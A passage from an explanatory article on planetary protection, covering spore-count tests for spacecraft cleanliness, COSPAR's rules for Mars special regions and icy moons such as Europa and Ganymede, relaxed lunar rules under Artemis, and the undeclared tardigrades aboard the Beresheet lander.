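Spacecraft clean rooms may make the problem worse, because repeated cleaning favours microbes that can tolerate it. One example is *Tersicoccus phoenicis*, a bacterium that biologists have found only in clean rooms. It does not form spores, so the 80°C step would probably kill it before it could be counted. A lander could carry large numbers of these bacteria and still pass the spore test.

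*Microbial biodiversity assessment of the European Space Agency's ExoMars 2016 mission* shows another limit of the test. Before engineers began assembling the spacecraft, the median counts in two clean rooms and a changing room were 19, 19 and 25 colonies per square metre. While the hardware was in the building, the medians were zero, and the last samples from the rooms and the spacecraft grew nothing. The cleaning worked, but once the count had reached zero, the test could no longer show whether more cleaning made any difference. The researchers therefore ran other cultures alongside it, including some for fungi and for microbes that live without oxygen or on very little food.

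### Possible replacements

The smallest change would be to test more of each sample. Staff normally leave up to three-quarters of the liquid from a wipe untested, which makes the results less precise. In *Qualification of Membrane Filtration for Planetary Protection Flight Implementation*, Stott, Morgan and colleagues (2022) studied passing the liquid through a filter and laying the filter on a dish of agar. NASA has approved this method, but it still finds only microbes that grow in the dish.

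Two chemical tests give results without the three-day wait. One measures ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, but spores contain very little of it. The other detects fragments of bacterial cell wall, whether the cells are alive or dead. NASA lets engineers use both to decide whether hardware needs more cleaning, but not to make the official spore count.

Genetic methods would let engineers identify the organisms in a sample instead of counting spores. A laboratory would extract all the DNA from the sample, sequence it and compare the results with a database. NASA's handbook suggests that engineers could also look for species or genes suited to survival on the target world. That would provide some evidence about whether the organisms could grow there, which is the weakest scientific step between a spore count and harm.

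Measuring contamination by DNA instead of spores faces several obstacles. Samples from spacecraft often contain 1,000 cells or fewer, and the chemicals used to process them contain stray DNA, so NASA wants the number of blank control samples to be at least 10% of the number of spacecraft samples. DNA can also outlast the cell it came from, so finding it does not show that anything is alive. COSPAR sets its limits in spores, and converting 300,000 spores into an amount of DNA would require knowing the ratio of spores to other microbes, which is uncertain by a factor of about 100. Regulators would probably have to choose a new limit, with no more evidence of harm than their predecessors had.

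Genetic methods have been slow to replace spore counts. The National Academies' *Summary of Procedures Currently Used to Assess Bioburden* (2006) described discussions of these methods as already under way, and the 2023 workshop report suggested that they could be ready by 2026. NASA's technical standard now lets a mission propose genetic analysis instead of spore counts, and NASA's January 2025 handbook outlines how to do it. But COSPAR's January 2026 policy still uses the spore test to define every limit on microbes aboard Mars missions.

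### Why the spore test has lasted

The test needs little more than swabs, dishes, a hot-water bath and an incubator. It is slow, but any competent microbiology laboratory can do it. The procedure is also standardized, and under the 2010 handbook a laboratory needed written approval from NASA's planetary protection officer to depart from it.

Spore counts can be used to compare missions decades apart. The first Viking lander had about 320 spores per square metre before sterilization, and Curiosity had 22. The comparison is approximate because Viking's figure was doubled to account for unrecovered spores, and later teams may have used a different correction. Even so, Curiosity was probably at least seven times cleaner than Viking was before sterilization. A new genetic test would have no results from earlier missions to compare with.

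Spores are also a cautious choice for judging sterilization. They resist heat, drying, radiation and many disinfectants better than most microbes do, so a treatment that kills spores should kill nearly everything else. This was a strong argument for counting spores on Viking, whose engineers baked the whole lander. It is weaker for landers that engineers mostly clean rather than bake, because the spore count has to represent all the other microbes still alive on board.

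A pass is therefore good evidence that technicians kept the sampled surfaces clean to a consistent standard. It does not show how many microbes of other kinds are aboard, or whether any of them could grow on Mars.

Even the consistent standard would be hard to keep on a crewed mission. Astronauts shed microbes all the time, so a count made before launch would soon be out of date. NASA's handbook concludes that engineers could not apply a fixed limit on spores per square metre to such a mission.

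## Stricter rules for wet places on Mars and for icy worlds

Since 1994, a Mars lander that isn't looking for life has only had to be about as clean as Viking was before it was sterilized with heat. That limit made sense only if Earth microbes could hardly grow anywhere on the planet. Around 2000, two NASA orbiters gave scientists reasons to doubt this for some places. Mars Global Surveyor photographed young gullies that water might have cut, and Mars Odyssey detected large amounts of ice just below the surface near the poles. Under the existing rules, a weather station could have carried up to 300,000 spores to either kind of place.

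COSPAR closed this gap in 2002, although no lander was known to have contaminated anything. It created Category IVc for missions that investigate a "special region" of Mars, whatever instruments they carry.

A special region is one where Earth organisms are likely to replicate, or one that scientists think has a high potential for living Martian organisms. The original definition, which the National Academies reprint, applied to places where liquid water was or might be present. Its examples were ground deep enough that liquid water was probable, the polar caps, and areas of hydrothermal activity. COSPAR has never identified a special region on the basis of possible Martian life, because nobody has information about such life.

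If a mission lands inside a special region, the whole lander may carry no more than 30 spores on its surfaces. If it lands elsewhere and then drives or drills into one, engineers can sterilize only the parts that will touch it, as long as they keep those parts clean until then. NASA did this for Phoenix, which landed in the far north in 2008 to dig for ice. Technicians sterilized its digging arm and sealed it in a protective bag that opened on Mars.

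A spacecraft could also create a special region, for example if it crashed and its heat source melted buried ice. COSPAR evaluates these risks case by case.

### How cold and how dry

The definition used the word "likely," which engineers could not measure. Scientists wanted simple indicators that they could model or observe from orbit, so they chose temperature and water activity.

Water activity measures how much of the water in a material is available to living things. It is the vapour pressure of water in the material divided by the vapour pressure of pure water at the same temperature. Pure water has a value of 1, a saturated solution of table salt about 0.75, and honey about 0.6. Most microbes cannot use the water in honey because the sugar holds it too tightly.

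To set the limits, reviewers looked for the coldest and driest conditions in which anyone had reported microbes reproducing, then subtracted a safety margin. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, list the results of five reviews:

| Review | Coldest growth on record | Temperature limit | Driest growth on record | Water activity limit |
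|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars scientists, 2006 | −15°C | −20°C | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR meeting, 2010 | −15°C | −25°C | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Mars scientists, 2014 | −18°C | −23°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| US and European review, 2015 | −18°C | −25°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR meeting, 2015 | −18°C | −28°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |

Between 2006 and 2015 the record low temperature for microbial growth fell by 3 degrees, but the limit fell by 8 because the margin also widened from 5 degrees to 10. Reviewers working from the same −18°C record chose three different limits, so the limit is partly a judgement about how cautious to be. A generous margin is reasonable because very slow growth is hard to observe, and a microbe that divided once a year would look dead in most experiments.

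The margin for water has been shrinking. Researchers have since reported growth at a water activity of 0.585, and others have calculated that growth might be possible down to 0.540. In a 2026 experiment that Doran and Olson-Francis also cite, DNA accumulated in imitation Martian soil at a water activity of 0.34 or lower. The microbes may have been replicating, but the DNA alone does not prove it. If later work confirms that they were, the limit is too high.

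This would matter less for Mars than it seems, because a place has to be warm enough and have enough available water at the same time. The ground on Mars dries out as it warms during the day, and the air is close to saturation only when it is extremely cold. According to the paper on the 2026 experiment, present-day Mars never meets both conditions at once.

In 2006, an American committee wanted to treat all of Mars as a special region until scientists knew more. The numerical limits allowed COSPAR to exclude most of the surface.

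### Dark streaks on slopes

In 2011 Alfred McEwen of the University of Arizona and colleagues described narrow dark streaks on steep Martian slopes. The streaks grow longer in the warm season, fade in the cold and return the next year. Salty water seeping downhill would explain the timing. In 2015 Lujendra Ojha and colleagues reported signs of hydrated salts on several such slopes, and NASA announced that liquid water still flowed on Mars.

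Other scientists thought the streaks were dry. Colin Dundas of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues found in 2017 that the streaks end where the slope becomes too gentle for dry sand to slide. Water would often have flowed further. Later work also suggested that some of the apparent salts came from data-processing errors. The dry explanation now looks stronger, though it does not fully account for the seasonal pattern.

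Planetary protection specialists advised missions to treat the streaks as special regions until someone showed that they were not. This affected Curiosity, whose route up Mount Sharp was due to pass within a few kilometres of some possible streaks. After the change to the rover's drill bits, NASA had barred it from touching ice or water, so in 2016 the agency considered photographing the streaks from a distance instead of driving up to them.

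The places where life seemed most plausible had thus become the hardest to visit. Removing a streak from the list was also difficult, because the best way to check whether it was wet would have been to go there.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it allows any sufficiently clean mission to visit a special region. Cleanliness also protects the mission's own results. If an unsterilized rover had found bacteria in a damp streak, scientists would have had the same argument they had over the Surveyor 3 camera, with much more at stake. And if Earth microbes can multiply anywhere on Mars, they would do the most damage in a wet place.

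This reply is convincing if a cleaner mission is likely to follow. If no agency will pay for one, the rule preserves a site for research that never takes place. Observations from orbit weakened the case for water at the streaks without risking contamination, but that took six years.

### Galileo and Cassini

The rules for the outer solar system have tightened more. In 1981, NASA specialists listed the chance of an Earth microbe growing on Jupiter's moon Europa as less than 1 in 100 trillion. NASA launched the Galileo probe to Jupiter in 1989, and the probe's magnetic measurements gave strong evidence of a salty ocean under Europa's ice.

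The discovery meant that Galileo itself was a contamination risk. The probe was running out of fuel, and nobody could rule out that it would eventually hit Europa, so in September 2003 controllers steered it into Jupiter, where it burned up. Cassini had found water vapour spraying from Saturn's moon Enceladus, and in September 2017 controllers sent it into Saturn to protect Enceladus and another moon, Titan. Both spacecraft were near the end of their fuel, so NASA gave up little by destroying them, but it had to act while it could still steer them.

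In 2000, a National Academies committee proposed a standard for Europa in *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*. Each mission was to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean with a living Earth organism "at any time in the future". Most of the committee thought an ocean justified more caution than Mars because a single organism might spread through all of it. Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019) likewise write in *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* that contamination would probably be local on Mars but could become global in an ocean.

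The committee took the figure of 1 in 10,000 from COSPAR's 1964 resolution, which used it to limit the chance that a lander had any living organism aboard. For Europa, the same figure limits the chance that a living organism reaches the ocean, so a spacecraft can carry billions of microbes and still comply.

Two groups on the committee disagreed with the majority. One thought slightly stricter versions of the Mars categories would be enough. The other argued that no known organism could survive the cold, dryness and radiation of the journey and then multiply in a salty ocean under enormous pressure. It called the chance of growth "indistinguishable from zero". The majority used 1 in a million for this chance in its sample calculation, at least 100 million times the 1981 figure for Europa. The majority had no measurement of growth in Europa's ocean and said it was being prudent because so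 much was unknown.

In 2012 another American committee objected to multiplying so many uncertain factors. Rettberg and colleagues report that it proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the destination lacks liquid water or key elements. But answering one of them still required calculating a probability, since it was about whether the spacecraft had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contacting a habitable environment within 1,000 years.

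### Europa Clipper

NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, will fly past Europa dozens of times, often at a height of about 25 kilometres. It is a Category III mission, so the team had to show that the chance of introducing a single living microbe into liquid water was below 1 in 10,000.

Sterilization alone could not achieve this. McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues (2021), in *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary*, calculated that engineers would have to cut the number of microbes by a factor of 10 trillion. Viking's baking was credited with cutting it by a factor of 10,000. The treatment needed for Europa Clipper would destroy most electronics and optics, or make them so unreliable that sterilizing them would do more harm than good.

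The team therefore calculated how likely it was that three things would all happen:

1. The spacecraft fails and hits Europa. The best estimate was about 1.3%.
2. The ice under some of the debris is resurfaced by the year 3000, which might carry microbes down to water. The best estimate was about 0.27%.
3. At least one microbe is still alive. The best estimate was about 68%.

Together these give about 2 in 100,000, or about a fifth of the limit. The most pessimistic inputs gave about 8 in 10,000, eight times the limit, but the model included other cautious assumptions, such as treating any resurfacing as contact with water.

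The team estimated the chance of resurfacing from the age of Europa's surface. If the surface is on average 20 million years old, the youngest age the team considered plausible, a given square kilometre has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being resurfaced in 1,000 years. Debris scattered over 100 square kilometres would have about a 1 in 200 chance. These low odds depend on the 1,000-year limit. Under the 2000 committee's standard, which had no end date, almost every patch would eventually be resurfaced, and the team would have had to show that radiation killed the microbes first.

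The first version of the calculation failed. According to Smith and Hendrickson (2022), in *Protecting ocean worlds*, it gave 1.5 in 10,000 before a workshop in November 2018, where outside experts reviewed the inputs. They supported several changes:

- The radiation dose that would count as sterilizing fell from 10 million rads to 2.5 million, the dose a Soviet team had considered sufficient half a century earlier.
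- The estimated number of living microbes for each spore fell from 60,000 to 1,200.
- Each fragment of debris would contaminate one square of the surface grid instead of four.
- The period that the calculation had to cover rose from 100 years to 1,000.

Most of these changes to the inputs made the target easier to meet, which looks suspicious because they came after the target was missed. But the longer period made it harder to meet, and there was evidence for some of the other changes. For example, JPL's newer data pointed to far fewer microbes per spore.

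The number of microbes aboard hardly affected the result, because with billions of them, some shielded from radiation, at least one was likely to survive. Killing 99.9% would still leave millions. Smith and Hendrickson report that engineers would have needed to remove more than 99.999999999% to change the risk noticeably.

NASA still set cleanliness limits of 300 spores per square metre for most hardware and 1,000 for parts that were hard to clean or would be sterilized by radiation or the heat of an impact. The limits came mainly from experience with Mars spacecraft. They may have prevented careless assembly, but they did little to reduce the calculated risk to Europa.

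### The 2026 policy, step by step

COSPAR's earlier rules for icy moons focused on Europa and Enceladus. The 2026 policy covers all icy worlds and lists 27 of them, including Pluto and four moons of Uranus. A mission team works through it as follows:

1. The team checks whether its target, or any other world it might hit, counts as an icy world.
2. If so, a flyby or orbiter starts in Category III and a lander in Category IV.
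3. The team can try to move the mission to Category II. It must show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation has to cover the chance of a crash, the worst plausible impact, and how quickly material could move down through the ice.
4. If the team succeeds, the mission has no limit on its microbes. Its main duties are documentation and clean-room assembly.
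5. If it fails, the team must show that the chance of a *living* organism reaching such a place is below 1 in 10,000. It can now take account of cleaning, radiation and other things that kill microbes.
6. If a lander will drive or drill into a place warmer than −28°C, the entire landed system must meet the same limit, and the team has to consider whether clean parts could pick up microbes on the way.

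The European spacecraft JUICE is an example of how a mission can qualify for Category II. It is due to orbit Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, from 2034. After its mission ends in October 2035, it will have no way to avoid hitting the surface, so the chance of a crash is effectively 100%.

The case for Category II therefore depends on how slowly material moves through the ice. A 2013 study, which COSPAR cites as an example, found that, across a range of impacts, debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than −28°C. The protected period ends about 965 years after the planned crash. To reach that ice before then, debris would have to move more than seven times as fast as in the study's fastest case. If the chance that the study is wrong by that much is below 1 in 10,000, the mission qualifies without sterilization.

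The calculation cannot show that the chance of an error is that small, because nobody has examined Ganymede's shell in detail, which is part of JUICE's mission. Space.com's *How the risk of biological contamination could complicate the fate of Europe's Jupiter mission* points out that the spacecraft might find thinner ice or a route to the ocean, and that COSPAR could then move Ganymede to a stricter category. By then JUICE would be in orbit and certain to crash, and controllers could at most choose a safer place for the impact. Europa Clipper is also due to end on Ganymede. Waldek's *NASA's Europa Clipper may crash into Ganymede* reports that NASA considers the risk minimal because the ice is so thick.

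The same argument probably fails for Europa. Pockets of water may lie close to the surface, and some observations suggest plumes that could connect the surface to water below. COSPAR considers it "very difficult" to show that debris on Europa or Enceladus would stay out of warm places for 1,000 years, so it expects missions there to remain in Categories III and IV.

JUICE has to meet the stricter standard for its two Europa flybys in July 2032. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (Witasse, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team based its case entirely on avoiding a collision. It added the chance of an accident around the flybys to the chance that a dead spacecraft would drift into Europa over 1,000 years, and the total was below 1 in 10,000. Clipper could not rely on avoiding a collision because its many close flybys made one too likely.

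### Why temperature replaced water, and why Ceres is on the list

The previous rules were based on liquid water. COSPAR switched to temperature because liquid water is not always habitable. Some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40°C, but no known organism can replicate in them.

COSPAR says this is because such brines have too little available water, which is true of very concentrated ones. But a brine in contact with ice at −40°C would have a water activity of about 0.68, well above the limit of 0.5, so inside an icy shell it is the cold that prevents growth. Doran and Olson-Francis make a similar point about ice at −28°C, which is also far above the limit. Temperature is therefore enough to decide whether a place on an icy world counts.

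The new test is looser for very cold brines but stricter for warm ice. COSPAR (2023) gives an example in which the ice on Enceladus is 5 kilometres thick and reaches −28°C at a depth of 4 kilometres. Debris would therefore count as a risk a kilometre before it reached the ocean.

The change makes little practical difference for Ganymede, because missions there already needed a similar analysis to stay in Category II. It matters more for Callisto and Ceres, which Rettberg and colleagues listed in 2019 as Category II without that condition.

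Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, was the least obvious candidate. Parts of its surface and the ground just below may not be mostly ice, and the available water may be below COSPAR's limit. Slides from a March 2024 presentation to the National Academies include the question of whether COSPAR should lower the required share of ice in a body's outer layer from 50% to 20% to include Ceres, or treat Ceres as a small body instead. COSPAR kept the 50% threshold and still included Ceres. It cited a general scientific consensus that the outer layer is more than half ice, and signs of liquid at depth and recent activity. It called the decision conservative.

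Much of that evidence came from NASA's Dawn spacecraft, which ran out of fuel in orbit around Ceres in 2018. NASA had required its orbit to remain stable for 50 years. An orbiter sent there today would start in Category III, and its team would have to consider what might happen over most of the next 1,000 years.

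## Lighter rules for the Moon under Artemis

COSPAR has eased its rules for most of the Moon, though it has tightened them for icy worlds. In 2019 it expected every lunar mission to supply a short set of documents and a list of its organic materials. By 2021, most landers had to list only the substances they released, mainly from their engines. During those two years, NASA was preparing Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon, and paying companies to deliver cargo there.

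The rule that COSPAR eased was fairly new. After Apollo, the Moon was in Category I, which requires almost nothing. According to *Evolving, Enabling and Ensuring Safety of Terrestrial, Orbital and Planetary Environments* (Seasly and Benardini, 2024), it moved to Category II in 2008, when COSPAR became concerned that missions might disturb ice near the poles.

### Why the ice matters if nothing can grow in it

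The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5°, so sunlight never reaches the floors of some polar craters. Parts of these permanently shadowed regions have been dark for two billion years or more. Temperatures there can fall below −220°C, cold enough to keep water, ammonia and carbon dioxide frozen for billions of years. When NASA deliberately crashed a rocket stage into Cabeus, one of these craters, instruments detected water, which made up about 5.6% of the debris by weight. They also detected ammonia and signs of simple organic compounds.

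The National Academies' *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020) explains what scientists hope to learn from this ice. Comets and asteroids may have brought the Moon the same organic compounds they brought to the young Earth, where geological activity has since erased the record. The proportion of heavy hydrogen in the ice could help show where Earth's oceans came from. Radiation may also have driven organic reactions in the top metre of the ground, similar to some that preceded the origin of life.

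Contamination could spoil this research even if every microbe died on arrival. Rocket exhaust contains water, carbon dioxide and traces of organic compounds, so a scientist who found these in a crater would need to work out whether they came from a comet or a lander.

### The Stern board and NASA's 2020 directive

In 2019 NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, asked an independent board led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern to review planetary protection as a whole. The board had about three months. Four of its 11 members came from industry, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*.

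The board recommended that NASA study how much of the Moon could return to Category I, and suggested that places with polar ice could stay in Category II. It argued that the change would "significantly simplify and enhance exploration opportunities" for government and companies, and that most of the Moon had little to do with the origin of life. It cited no research for the claim about the origin of life, although it cited some for its advice on Mars.

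A National Academies committee responded in *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) that the Moon preserves a record of about four billion years of impacts, which bears on how life began on Earth. The committee also doubted that Category II was much of a burden, since even a student team building a small satellite would already have an equipment list that nearly met the requirements. Calculating flight paths might be harder for such a team, but the committee could not establish what that cost.

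The committee saw a good practical reason to relax the rule, since it would be "essentially impossible" to list every organic material present in quantities above 1 kilogram once people were living and mining on the Moon. It therefore agreed that NASA and lunar scientists should study the question, and thought Category I might suit landings in areas scientists had already explored and documented.

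NASA changed its rules before anyone had done such a study. In July 2020 its administrator, Jim Bridenstine, announced an interim directive that put most of the Moon in Category I, with no requirements. The polar regions stayed in Category II. So did the Apollo landing sites and other historic sites, mainly to protect biological material the astronauts had left behind, SpaceNews reported. Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) quotes Bridenstine as saying that NASA had to avoid contaminating important sites "from a biological perspective". Missions to Category II areas had to list all the biological material they carried, living or dead.

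### What the scientists found afterwards

That September and October, at NASA's request, another National Academies committee examined which parts of the Moon needed protection. It concluded that microbes were not a problem because they could not multiply on the surface, natural processes would not carry them into buried ice, and scientists could compare any they found with known Earth organisms. The committee called the biological inventory "not scientifically justified", but still wanted missions to report any organisms they carried on purpose.

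Exhaust was a more plausible threat, so the National Academies committee estimated how much could build up:

1. A one-ton lander releases about 160 kilograms of exhaust that could reach the surface. For a 100-ton lander carrying a crew, the figure is about 12,800 kilograms.
2. If all of it froze evenly across the Moon's 17,000 square kilometres of permanently shadowed ground, the large lander would leave less than a milligram per square metre.
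3. Suppose a scientist then collected the top half-centimetre of soil. Even if the lander burned hydrogen, which produces mostly water, its exhaust would supply less than 0.00001% of the sample's weight. The Cabeus debris contained at least 500,000 times as much water.

Complex organic molecules would be rarer still. Formic acid, for example, makes up a few parts per billion of the exhaust from a methane engine.

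The weakest assumption is that the exhaust spreads evenly, because ground close to a landing site could receive far more than the average. The committee also left out leaks from spacesuits and vehicles, and it had no time to look closely at how sensitive future experiments would be. It thought the contamination would probably be small but could not say how much would be harmful. It also did not have enough information to decide whether missions should have to report their exhaust.

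### Categories II, IIa and IIb

COSPAR's panel recommended its own change on 18 May 2021. It kept the whole Moon in Category II but divided landings according to where they were going. The 2026 policy has these categories:

| Category | Missions | What they are expected to report |
|---|---|---|
| II | Orbiters and flybys | Basic planetary protection documents |
| IIa | Landings outside the areas in IIb | The same documents, plus the organic vapours, leftover propellant and exhaust products they release or leave behind |
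| IIb | Landings in any permanently shadowed region, south of 79°S or north of 86°N | The same documents, plus a complete inventory of organic materials above 1 kilogram, including those in any smaller payloads |

The two polar zones cover 1.04% of the Moon's surface, and the southern one is more than seven times as large as the northern one. Seasly and Benardini report that the boundaries are based on data from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. In *Understanding the Impact of Exploration on the Lunar Volatile System*, Prem (2026) finds it unclear why the north and south are treated differently, and notes that some permanently shadowed ground does not trap these substances.

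For most of the Moon, COSPAR's new rule was stricter than NASA's directive, because missions still had to report their landers' exhaust. NASA cancelled the directive that September, after 14 months, and adopted COSPAR's categories.

Keeping the exhaust report made scientific sense because a lander can contaminate polar ice without going near a pole. In a simulation in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Spacecraft exhaust poses challenge for lunar ices* (2020), water vapour from a 1,200-kilogram lander spread around the entire Moon within hours, and about 20% of it eventually froze near the poles. Paiva and Sinibaldi (2025), in *Can Spacecraft‐Borne Contamination Compromise Our Understanding of Lunar Ice Chemistry?*, modelled exhaust from Argonaut, a planned European lander, and also found that it could travel around the whole Moon.

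### Science or convenience

Seasly and Benardini, who both worked at NASA, present the history of the lunar rules as an example of policy responding to scientific consensus. That is a fair description of how COSPAR chose what to regulate. COSPAR had surveyed lunar scientists, who generally agreed that the shadowed regions were valuable. Its decision to require reports on chemicals but not microbes also matches the National Academies' findings.

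The needs of crewed and commercial missions probably explain why the question came up in 2019. Researchers had not recently discovered that the rest of the Moon was unimportant to the origin of life. COSPAR had moved the Moon to Category II because of the polar ice, and the case for treating other areas differently was just as good in 2008, but the missions had since changed. The Stern board's first finding was that private and very cheap missions were "profoundly and rapidly changing" the context of planetary protection, and it wanted the policy to recognize that encouraging private missions was a national objective. NASA then issued its directive before the scientific study. Science had more influence on the rule that COSPAR adopted than on the timing.

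The lighter rules changed little for operators. Category II had never limited what a lander could carry, so landers away from the poles were spared only some paperwork. The formal requirements for missions to the south pole barely changed. Those missions are still expected to supply the full inventory, which the National Academies had said would be essentially impossible for a crewed base.

### A duty to report

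NASA deals with that problem by accepting rough estimates. Benardini, Lalime and Spry told a National Academies committee in March 2026 that lunar missions face no limits on the type or amount of organic material they carry (*Office of Planetary Protection Update*, 2026). Missions report an estimate before launch and update it at the end. They can give amounts in broad ranges, and engineers can take most of the information from lists they already keep.

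Eleven projects sent in reports through a single manager for the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. NASA found that it had to give teams clearer instructions on what counted as organic, how much of a material a team could leave out of its report, and how accurate the figures had to be.

Benardini and colleagues also said that crews and biological payloads were not a concern. This goes further than the 2020 National Academies committee, which had wanted missions to report organisms carried on purpose and had analyzed microbes in detail only for uncrewed landers. Astronauts bring far more microbes, but even those that survived in shadowed ground would not be expected to grow, so NASA is probably right not to limit the microbes that crews bring. There is less reason to drop the report on biological payloads, since filing one would take very little effort.

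Apollo shows how such records can help. Chemists found amino acids in Apollo samples, at no more than 43 parts per billion, and carbon isotopes suggested that most came from contamination on Earth. Engine exhaust was another possible source, but samples taken near the Apollo 17 lander contained no more amino acids than samples from farther away, so the researchers ruled out exhaust as the main source. They could make this comparison only because they knew where the lander had stood and where the samples had been collected.

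An operator that reports badly faces few consequences. COSPAR's policy is voluntary. NASA can enforce its contracts, and the Stern board suggested that it could also make future business depend on compliance, but the board warned against overusing that power. After the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed in 2019 with undeclared tardigrades aboard, the board recommended punishing whoever was responsible instead of adding checks for everyone.

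Someone would first have to notice the bad report. When NASA asks only for rough figures, a careless estimate looks much like an honest one, and nobody is likely to inspect the lander afterwards. Most of the harm would fall on later scientists. If a company left a coolant off its list and a drill found the same compound in polar ice 30 years later, scientists checking the records could wrongly conclude that it was native to the Moon.

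Benardini and colleagues at NASA said that the pace and complexity of lunar missions were "starting to call into question the value and intent of reporting". The committee they were addressing asked how inventories could identify harmful contamination when nobody had yet measured the natural ice up close, according to the slides of the National Academies' *Committee on Planetary Protection Concluding Session* (2026). Prem, who models spacecraft exhaust on the Moon, told the same committee that the records were valuable. She also wanted details that COSPAR's inventory does not cover, such as landing paths and thruster directions.

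### More landings, same ice

Two commercial landers carrying NASA instruments reached the Moon in early 2025. Blue Ghost Mission 1 landed on a plain far from the poles, in Category IIa territory. IM-2 tipped over near the south pole, inside the IIb zone. Artemis II took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 without landing. That January, Benardini and colleagues had listed the Artemis II pre-launch report among their recent work and said they were still planning the category and report for Artemis III. The White House wants Americans back on the Moon by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030.

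Prem estimates that future landings could leave 36 to 148 tons of water in permanently shadowed ground near the south pole, where the natural surface frost amounts to only about 60 tons. The percentages in the 2020 study are tiny because it compares exhaust with the buried ice, which may amount to billions of tons, while Prem compares it with the surface frost. Under the study's assumptions, one 100-ton lander burning hydrogen could add at most about 10 tons of water. Six such landings could match the surface frost if all that water froze in the shadowed regions, or about 30 if only a fifth did. Exhaust is therefore a much greater threat to studies of surface frost than to deep drilling.

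Reporting cannot fully solve this problem, because a list of exhaust products does not show what the frost was like before they arrived. The 2020 committee thought scientists should learn to tell natural deposits from exhaust before many more missions landed. COSPAR's Florence group had similarly argued in 1964 that searches for life on Mars should go first. But the lunar categories do not set an order for missions or put any area off limits. In March 2026 the National Academies committee said NASA should publish any "keep out" zones it was using informally when it approved polar landing sites, and called for an objective analysis of whether such zones were needed.

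Orbiters can also end up in the ice. David (2026), in *Can we protect historic sites on the moon from the coming lunar rush?*, reports that controlled crashes are becoming an attractive way to dispose of them. Orbiter missions normally don't supply an inventory, but NASA's guidance requires one if the chance of the spacecraft coming down in a IIb area within 15 years is above 1 in 1,000.

NASA's lunar rules may soon change again. The title of its 2021 requirements mentions only robotic missions, and in March 2026 staff were still revising the text to cover crewed missions. The review that Isaacman ordered in September also covers the Moon, and its recommendations are due before any Artemis crew lands.

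## Private missions and the gap in authorization

Lunar reporting works only if operators know what they are carrying. The Israeli lander Beresheet carried animals that its own operators knew nothing about.

Beresheet lifted off from Florida on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. SpaceIL, an Israeli nonprofit, ran the mission, and Israel Aerospace Industries built the craft. The cargo included the Lunar Library, a 30-million-page archive the size of a DVD. The Arch Mission Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to keep a backup of human knowledge in space, supplied it. That August the foundation's founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for decades in a dried-out state. Physics World's *Anything to declare* reports that it also contained DNA from human hair and blood.

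Spivack had meant to save the biological cargo for later missions, according to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. He changed his mind a few weeks before he had to hand over the archive. He told Mashable, "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," referring to both SpaceIL and the builder, as The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* explains.

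The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, didn't know either. It had approved the payload in July 2018. A space lawyer later obtained the approval through a records request and described it in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*. The approval lists SpaceIL's hazardous materials and mission plans, but no animals.

The tardigrades almost certainly did no damage. The journalist who broke the story told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) that dried-out tardigrades can't reproduce, though he thought the archive had probably survived the crash. The crash probably killed the tardigrades, judging by later experiments in which researchers fired them from a gun. They turned to "mush" above a certain speed, according to CosmoQuest's *Tardigrades Designed for High Impact Collisions* (2021). Beresheet hit the Moon at a few hundred metres per second, which was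 below that speed, but the researchers judged that the shock from a metal spacecraft would have been worse than in the tests.

### Whether anyone broke a rule

Spivack probably didn't break COSPAR's rules. The Moon was in Category II, which required documents but did not ban organisms, and the tardigrades weighed far less than the 1-kilogram threshold for listing an organic material.

It is harder to say whether American law bound Beresheet to COSPAR's rules. The Space Review argues that the rules became binding because the FAA used them in its review. This probably goes too far, since the publication's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* concedes that the FAA cannot order a payload's owner to follow a non-binding policy. The FAA can, however, demand accurate information. SpaceIL had described its mission as Category II, and applicants must report any material change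 to what they have told the agency.

It is a federal crime to knowingly conceal a material fact from the government, with a sentence of up to five years. A prosecutor would have faced two problems:

- The FAA's list of required information covered such things as weight, orbit and hazardous materials. It did not ask about organisms, so a defence lawyer could argue that the tardigrades were not material.
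- SpaceIL had applied for the review, and it could not knowingly conceal something nobody had told it. Spivack knew, but he was not the applicant.

The Space Review answers the first problem well. Taping down a part to control its temperature is routine, but adding animals to the tape changes what the payload is for, and other agencies should have had the chance to judge the risk. The second problem is more serious because the disclosure rules were written for applicants and their contractors, and it is unclear how far they apply to a supplier who hides something from both.

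People reacted with curiosity and outrage, but officials did little. The year before, Swarm Technologies, an American startup, had launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused it a licence. In that case, by contrast, the FCC had clear authority and fined the company $900,000. A few weeks later Swarm raised $25 million from investors, who were counting on those satellites, so even that penalty may not have deterred anyone.

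### A car sent past Mars

In February 2018 SpaceX tested its Falcon Heavy rocket by launching a Tesla sports car that belonged to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The car went into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars. SpaceX did not sterilize the car, and no American law required the company to do so.

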